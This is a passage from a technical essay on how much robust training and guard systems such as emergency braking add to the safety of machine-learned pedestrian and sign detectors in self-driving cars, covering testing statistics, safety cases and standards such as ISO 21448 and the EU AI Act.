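Pai also limits the share of images missed on any one approach to 18.7 percent, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This works better as a warning than as a strict limit, because a detector with independent misses at a rate of exactly 10 percent would exceed it on 11 percent of approaches.

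Changing the rule for combining images can achieve as much as retraining the network. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss about 17 percent of images and still meet the target. But the system would probably raise more false alarms, which Pai leaves to later work.

### Separating fragile misses from the rest

Pai's calculation does not say how many misses robust training could prevent. For this, Pai proposes to divide the model's error into two parts:

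total error = error due to lack of robustness + remaining error.

Pai suggests treating abnormal inputs, such as disturbed images, as part of the conditions that the model must handle, and counting failures on them in the same units as other failures, but leaves the details to future work. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues against separate requirements for performance and robustness. It proposes a single performance requirement that includes the conditions under which it must hold, such as how much the camera may have degraded.

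To use the division, an engineer needs a rule for deciding which misses are fragile. The engineer could go through a log of recorded misses and count a miss as fragile if the model detects the object in most copies of the image with a little realistic noise or movement added. Counting every miss that some tiny change could correct would be too loose, because in a picture with thousands of pixels a carefully chosen change can often reverse a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

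Suppose a car's camera system misses 100 of every million pedestrians, and 30 of those misses are fragile. Robust training halves the fragile misses but raises the others by a tenth, because it lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. The car might also have an emergency brake with its own sensor, which catches either 90 or 60 percent of the camera's misses.

| Per million pedestrians | Fragile misses | Other misses | All misses | Uncaught if the brake catches 90% | Uncaught if the brake catches 60% |
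|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 | 70 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Robust training | 15 | 77 | 92 | 9.2 | 36.8 |

Robust training alone reduces misses by 8 percent. The brake alone reduces uncaught misses by 90 percent, or by 60 percent if it tends to fail in the same scenes as the camera.

More generally, let s be the fragile share of misses, a the fraction of fragile misses that training removes, and b the fraction by which the other misses increase. Then

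fall in misses = s × a − (1 − s) × b.

At best, a = 1 and b = 0, and robustness removes the whole fragile share of the misses, s, which is 30 percent here. The total could fall further if the training also reduced the other misses, but that would not be because the model was more robust to small changes.

Robust training can also increase the total number of misses. In the example, this happens if b exceeds about 21 percent. That is a realistic risk, since adversarial training raised the ordinary errors of one CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench by 45 percent. If the other misses in the example rose that much, the total would go from 100 to about 117.

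### When the model and its guard fail together

If a model and its guard each fail once in 10,000 times, they will fail together once in 100 million times only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the two rates simplistic, because some scenes are hard for any sensor or program to interpret, so both parts may fail at once. They see no feasible way to prove independence. Their example of a hard scene is an accident in San Francisco in which another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. They doubt any test set would have included such a scene.

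The brake can work in about 90 percent of test encounters but in only 60 percent of those where the camera misses the pedestrian. Suppose one encounter in 100 happens in a very dark place, where the brake fails 70 percent of the time, and it fails 10 percent of the time elsewhere. It then works in 89 percent of all encounters. But if half of the camera's misses happen in those dark places, the brake works in only 60 percent of them. Engineers therefore need to test a guard on the scenes that the model gets wrong, not on a general sample.

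The guard also changes how much robustness improves safety. Suppose that, of the 100 misses in the example, the brake catches 20 of the 30 fragile ones and all 70 of the others. All ten uncaught misses are then fragile, so robust training that halves fragile misses also halves uncaught ones. If the brake instead catches 28 of the fragile misses and 62 of the others, the same training reduces uncaught misses only from 10 to 9. Robustness can therefore reduce failures by at most the fragile share of the misses that get past the guard, which may be much higher or lower than the fragile share of all misses.

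For this reason, Burton argues that engineers should establish a guard's effectiveness separately for each class of error. For example, if slight noise in the picture makes the camera miss a pedestrian, a radar might still detect the pedestrian, since the noise doesn't affect it. But heavy rain might affect both sensors.

### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

Detectors' overall miss rates are the best known of these quantities, at least for recorded scenes. Benchmarks also measure how much robust training reduces errors under attack and how much it raises ordinary errors, but mostly in image classification rather than pedestrian detection.

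The evidence on emergency brakes is patchier. Volvo's simulations of the crash in Tempe were encouraging but assumed perfect sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Neither result measures how often emergency brakes would prevent a crash in the scenes that a particular camera system misses.

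The fragile share is the least certain number in the example. Burton's analysis of pedestrian detection separates misses caused by lack of robustness from misses caused by gaps in the training data, but neither Burton nor Pai gives proportions. The 30 percent is therefore only an assumption, and the 8 percent depends on it.

### Why testing can't confirm very low failure rates

Counting failures in use can replace these estimates for common failures, but not for very rare ones. For airliners, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. Confirming the rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would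 still need more than a century.

Even a billion hours would not be conclusive. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn).

A system that fails once in a billion hours would get through a billion-hour test without a failure 37 percent of the time, and one that fails twice as often would do so 14 percent of the time. A tester would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours.

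Small improvements are also hard to confirm. In the pedestrian example, robust training reduces misses from 100 to 92 per million. A tester would need about 24 million pedestrian encounters for each version of the model to have a four in five chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Running both versions on the same recordings could reduce this to about 3 million. The brake's larger reduction, 90 percent, could be detected with only about 110,000 encounters per version.

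Engineers of conventional software need less testing because they start with other evidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor has examined a system's design and is 95 percent confident that it has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, the assessor can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. If the first year of service is 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to put the system into service, and failure-free operation can then justify each later year.

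This shortcut is hard to apply to a learned model. The initial confidence comes from a detailed understanding of the system, which engineers lack for such models, and the model almost certainly has faults, since every useful classifier has fragile inputs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies a related method to classifiers in vehicles. The method covers all the starting beliefs that fit an assessor's earlier evidence and gives the conclusion least favourable to the software. That conclusion still holds only if the operational profile stays the same.

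### How one test can speak for its neighbourhood

An ordinary test shows that a model is right about one input. A certificate extends that result to every input within ε of it, provided they all have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues' method has the same purpose. They describe it as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original one, but they sample each neighbourhood instead of proving anything about it.

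With certificates, the benefit is easy to express. If the certified cells together contain a share C of the operational profile, and their labels are right, then

chance of an error in use ≤ 1 − C.

Checking every cell of the Siemens square by sampling takes about 40 minutes, at 0.04 seconds per cell, and a proof for every cell might also be practical. Certificates could support a failure rate of one in a billion inputs only if the cells without one contained no more than a billionth of the profile. Cells that the boundary crosses can never have a certificate, so that would require almost no inputs to fall near the boundary.

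For camera images, the neighbourhoods are far too small to cover the profile. A certificate for one picture of a pedestrian covers the same view with slight sensor noise, but not another pedestrian in another street. It can save a tester from repeating the same scene with different noise, but it doesn't reduce the number of different scenes the tester needs.

Certificates also would not shorten the final test of the whole car. Suppose they ruled out every fragile miss in the pedestrian example, cutting misses from 100 per million to 70. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate was below some target, a tester would still need to observe a number of encounters equal to three divided by that target, with no misses. The car would be more likely to pass, though, because it would miss fewer pedestrians.

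## What safety engineers and standards accept as evidence

A safety case presents the evidence for deciding whether a hazardous system is safe enough to go into service. Engineers break a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe", into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. A robustness result belongs in a safety case only if one of those narrower claims depends on it.

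### Looking for a claim that robustness supports

Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, discuss local robustness and the tools that try to prove it in a note on verifying learned components. The note is part of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). They write that "we fail to see the claim" that local robustness could support about the safety of an autonomous system.

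One of their reasons is that the distances are arbitrary. Researchers usually choose ε, the distance that a proof covers, to be small enough that people can't see the change. But Khlaaf and Ryan point out that the usual measures of distance match human sight poorly. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original while one looks almost identical to it and the other looks very different.

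This is a serious problem for camera images, but less so for inputs with physical units. An engineer can derive ε from a thermometer's typical error, for example. Khlaaf and Ryan also call Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, promising for systems that engineers have already specified in full. Its main test was a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Conventional software already did this job with a large table that matches sensor readings to advice, so there were definite requirements to check the network against. Nobody can write such a specification for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

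They also object that nobody can list all future inputs, so proofs about a set of test pictures don't cover whatever the car meets next. Ordinary testing has the same limitation. Certified accuracy is therefore not a guarantee about the road, but it may still be useful as evidence.

Khlaaf and Ryan's third objection is that attackers rarely need an invisible change. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it. They cite a group of leading researchers on adversarial examples who looked for a realistic attack that had to be unnoticeable and found no compelling one. However, covering a sign can only hide it, and an attacker who wants a car to read a sign that isn't there needs to fool the model, as the posters disguised as street art did in two production cars. Those posters changed the scene far more than any benchmark's ε allows, so a proof of local robustness would not have applied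 to them.

A year later, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety cases for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. They concluded that proofs of local robustness add limited confidence, and that small changes to the input pose very little risk to systems such as self-driving vehicles. Khlaaf and Ryan are among the authors and the passage refers back to the team's earlier work, so this is not an independent second opinion.

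The same templates do include a use for robustness results. Bloomfield and colleagues list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety case. One is that the trained model may be unstable, and they suggest testing it with small changes to its inputs, such as added noise. A robustness test could therefore support a narrow claim like "the noise this camera produces does not change the detector's answer". That does not address many other defeaters, such as biased training data or trials that left out critical situations, but it is more than Khlaaf and Ryan had found.

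In the 2025 revision of their report on assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety depends on the system perceiving its surroundings accurately, and that robustness is the wrong goal because a stable answer may be wrong. They add that a car combines several sensors, so a robust reading of each one isn't enough. In the Uber crash, the pedestrian's label kept changing partly because the software switched which sensor it relied on. They also note that methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

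They are right about the goal, but the goal doesn't determine which evidence to collect. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy on every scene a car will meet. Evidence that its output is stable extends each measurement slightly, to noisier versions of the same scene.

### Guards and the picture they rely on

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety cases, from those that rely on learned components working to those that assume nothing about them and rely entirely on guards. They prefer to stay close to the guards-only end.

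This is easy to arrange for some systems. Suppose a learned program flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can track the drone's position and take over if it is about to leave. The safety case then needs no evidence about the learned program. A driverless shuttle needs much less sophisticated perception if it runs on its own closed track.

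A guard for a car in ordinary traffic needs information about what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the car's software into a perception part, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses that picture to choose what to do. Conventional software can check the chosen action, for example by calculating whether the car has room to stop. But if the perception part has missed a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a guard that uses the same picture won't protect the pedestrian. The picture shows an empty lane, so the guard approves the car's speed even though its calculation is correct.

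The table summarises the eight arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby compare. An "action guard" checks the car's decisions, and a "simple backup" is a system such as automatic emergency braking, built without machine learning.

| Arrangement | Source of the guard's picture of the road | Can engineers assure its safety? |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | None | No |
| Simple backup | Its own sensors | Yes, but it intervenes crudely |
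| Action guard | The main system's picture | No |
| Action guard and simple backup | The main picture for the guard, own sensors for the backup | Yes, because of the backup |
| Action guard with its own learned perception | A separate picture | No, unless something compares the two pictures |
| Action guard and two different learned perception systems | One picture built by both systems | Weakly |
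| The same, with a simple backup | As above, with own sensors for the backup | Yes, and the backup should act less often |
| The same, with several backups for different kinds of driving | As above | Yes, with more suitable interventions |

Assuring a system means justifying confidence in it, which is different from making it safe. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a system they can't assure may still behave well. A guard with its own learned perception would probably detect some pedestrians that the main system missed, but nobody could say in advance how many.

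Combining different perception systems gives only weak assurance because they may fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five sensors each have 90 percent precision and recall and err independently, a majority vote raises both to 99.1 percent. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that are reported. But if all five sensors were trained without pictures of some object, they might all miss it, and then voting would not help.

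Every arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby consider fully assurable therefore includes a simple backup. Such a backup may not cover every hazard. Emergency braking responds to obstacles ahead, but crashes happen in many other ways, and one US study used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. Some hazards involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents San Francisco has reported in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A backup may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly judged safe to drive over.

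A guard can also fail to work as designed. In the second part of their 2020 report, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe tests of a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a small laboratory. The cart used a camera and a learned detector, and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) served as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot. The lidar either missed an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance inaccurately. After the team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart still stopped much later than it should have, according to the lidar's log. At other times, the cart misjudged a safe distance and braked unnecessarily, and after a single brake command it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely.

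The team's tests of the cart in a virtual environment had not revealed the lidar's failure in the blind spot. The cart was an early prototype, so its faults are weak evidence of how often guards fail in cars on sale, but they show that engineers have to test a guard as carefully as the model it checks.

### What a robust model adds to a guarded system

Nuclear power stations have layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions move towards danger, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if conditions become dangerous. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. Engineers would need only modest confidence in the learned layers, which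 are there to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

Robust training could help with that job, and the benefit would not be limited to fewer abrupt stops. For accidents that the backup is there to prevent,

accidents per hour = d × q,

where d is the number of times per hour that the car needs the backup, and q is the chance that the backup fails when needed. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of fatal accidents at about one in a billion hours. If the backup fails once in 10,000 times, the car may need it only once in 100,000 hours. A safety case that gave the model no credit at all could not show this, because it would have to assume that the car needs the backup constantly. Unless the backup is almost perfect, the safety case must include some evidence of how often the model errs.

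Robustness therefore supports a safety claim, contrary to Khlaaf and Ryan's complaint. It supports the claim that the car seldom needs its backup, to the extent that small disturbances cause that need. As with the fragile misses in the pedestrian example, robust training can remove at most the part of d that such disturbances cause. The objection that ε is arbitrary remains unanswered, since training helps only if it covers the disturbances that actually occur.

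Guards do not make robustness unnecessary. Some hazards can't be guarded against without machine learning. A guard can use radar to detect an obstacle, but not to read a temporary speed limit. Bloomfield and Rushby concede in their position paper that a guard may itself need learned perception. A guard that only checks whether an output is plausible can also miss instability in the model. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a small change in the input can greatly alter a model's output while leaving it within the range that the guard allows. For example, if slight noise changes the reading of a sign from 30 to 60 mph, the guard may accept both readings because both are real speed limits. A more stable model would prevent this error.

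The chapter *Safety* proposes checking whether altered copies of an image keep the same label. This check can also run while the car is driving and warn the system when the label changes. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a guard, which alters the features with the most influence on the model. They caution that it is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar scenes, because the model may give the same answer for every copy of an input unlike anything it was trained on. Robust training might make this problem worse, because a model trained to keep its answer will also keep some of its wrong answers, so the guard would give fewer warnings when they were needed.

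The third reply concerns attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues judge the risk from small changes to be very small, which is plausible when the changes are accidental but less convincing when an attacker chooses them. One poster at a junction could cause a rare error in every passing car that runs the same software.

This reply weakens the argument that such errors are too rare to matter, but it supports only some kinds of robustness work. Manufacturers have reason to test their cars against stickers, posters and projected images, but less reason to pay for proofs about invisible pixel changes, because a roadside attacker doesn't need to keep the changes invisible. The reply applies better to chat services, because attacks on them take little effort. Khlaaf and Ryan's objection about covering signs, which they made about road vehicles, has no obvious equivalent for chat services.

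### Deriving a requirement from a hazard

Some of the dispute disappears if engineers start with the hazard and then ask how robust the model has to be. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, AMLAS, developed at the University of York. Engineers work through six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and build a safety case along the way. In the second stage, they must set at least one requirement for the model's performance and one for its robustness.

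The worked example is a detector that has to find stop signs. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles. This gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. Use the camera's frame rate, the way the car's software combines frames and the distance it needs to stop to work out how often the detector must succeed in a single frame.

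Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these three requirements into one benchmark score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For robustness, the detector must keep this score as conditions change. There are 1,728 combinations of conditions, made up of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden.

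Engineers choose these ranges based on what the car will meet on the road, so they are not arbitrary in the way Khlaaf and Ryan object to. The ranges also describe a different property from local robustness, because heavy rain changes an image far more than a typical ε allows.

The translation into a score is the weak point of the example. Average precision is roughly the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A detector that never reported a false sign but found only 90 percent of the real ones would score about 0.90. It would meet the benchmark requirement but not the requirement to find the sign in 95 percent of frames. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that the score they choose satisfies the underlying requirements, but they give no calculation showing this for 0.90. Like Pai's limit on missed images, the 95 percent figure permits a detector that misses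 a few signs in every frame where they appear.

### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in a road vehicle has broken but its sensors or software are not good enough for the situation, as when glare hides a pedestrian from a camera. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they haven't thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives more specific guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats robustness as one of several properties that may matter for safety. Under both, manufacturers have to set and justify their own targets.

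Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must make a high-risk system accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" degree, and the system has to stay that way for as long as it is in use. The Article uses "robustness" more broadly than researchers who study decision boundaries do. The term includes resilience to faults and errors in the system or its surroundings, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. The Article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A developer could therefore meet part of the robustness requirement by adding a guard, without changing the model.

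The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

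Companies that breach the duty risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the law doesn't specify how an auditor should check for robustness, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. To find out what such an audit should include, they selected 74 studies from 2,890 search results and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement.

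About 81 percent of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements had strong support. In response to the practitioners' comments, Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, on parts of a system that come from outside suppliers. The high agreement is partly to be expected, because many of the requirements probably reflected practitioners' views already. The main database searches were limited to studies that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys. The team has not tested whether audits that follow the requirements find more faults or prevent harm.

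Owotogbe and colleagues also insist that every claim of robustness name the system, the kind of change and the acceptable result, because robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. Under this rule, a company could not present a score on a pixel benchmark as evidence about fog. The rule does not specify what result should count as acceptable.

None of these documents gives a rule for converting a robustness score into a level of risk. The National Academies' 2025 report doesn't either, though it compares benchmark error rates with the failure rates that standards allow. AMLAS comes closest, because engineers using it start with a tolerable number of missed signs and work towards a score, but they have to repeat the argument for every system. A general rule would probably be misleading, because the simulated stop-sign tests showed that the same detector can be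 adequate in a car that brakes hard but dangerous in one that brakes gently.

### What expert judgement can settle

There are fewer sceptics than the number of publications suggests, because Robin Bloomfield is an author or editor of the 2020 report, the 2021 templates and both works with Rushby. The arguments could still be right, but their agreement adds little weight, because people who work together tend to share assumptions. None of these works compares how often the same system fails with an ordinary model and with a robust one.

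Safety engineers can reach some conclusions without such an experiment. A guard that receives only the main system's account of its surroundings cannot react to a pedestrian missing from that account, which anyone can check by tracing the information through the system. Experience with other hazardous technology also helps engineers notice problems that a benchmark leaves out, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine without touching it.

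How much a robust model contributes to safety depends on frequencies that experience with other systems can't supply. Bloomfield and colleagues call the added confidence "limited", and they may well be right about self-driving vehicles, but they give no figure that a test could confirm or refute. An engineer could get one by logging every time a car needs its backup and checking, as with fragile misses, how often a slight change to the recording removes the need.
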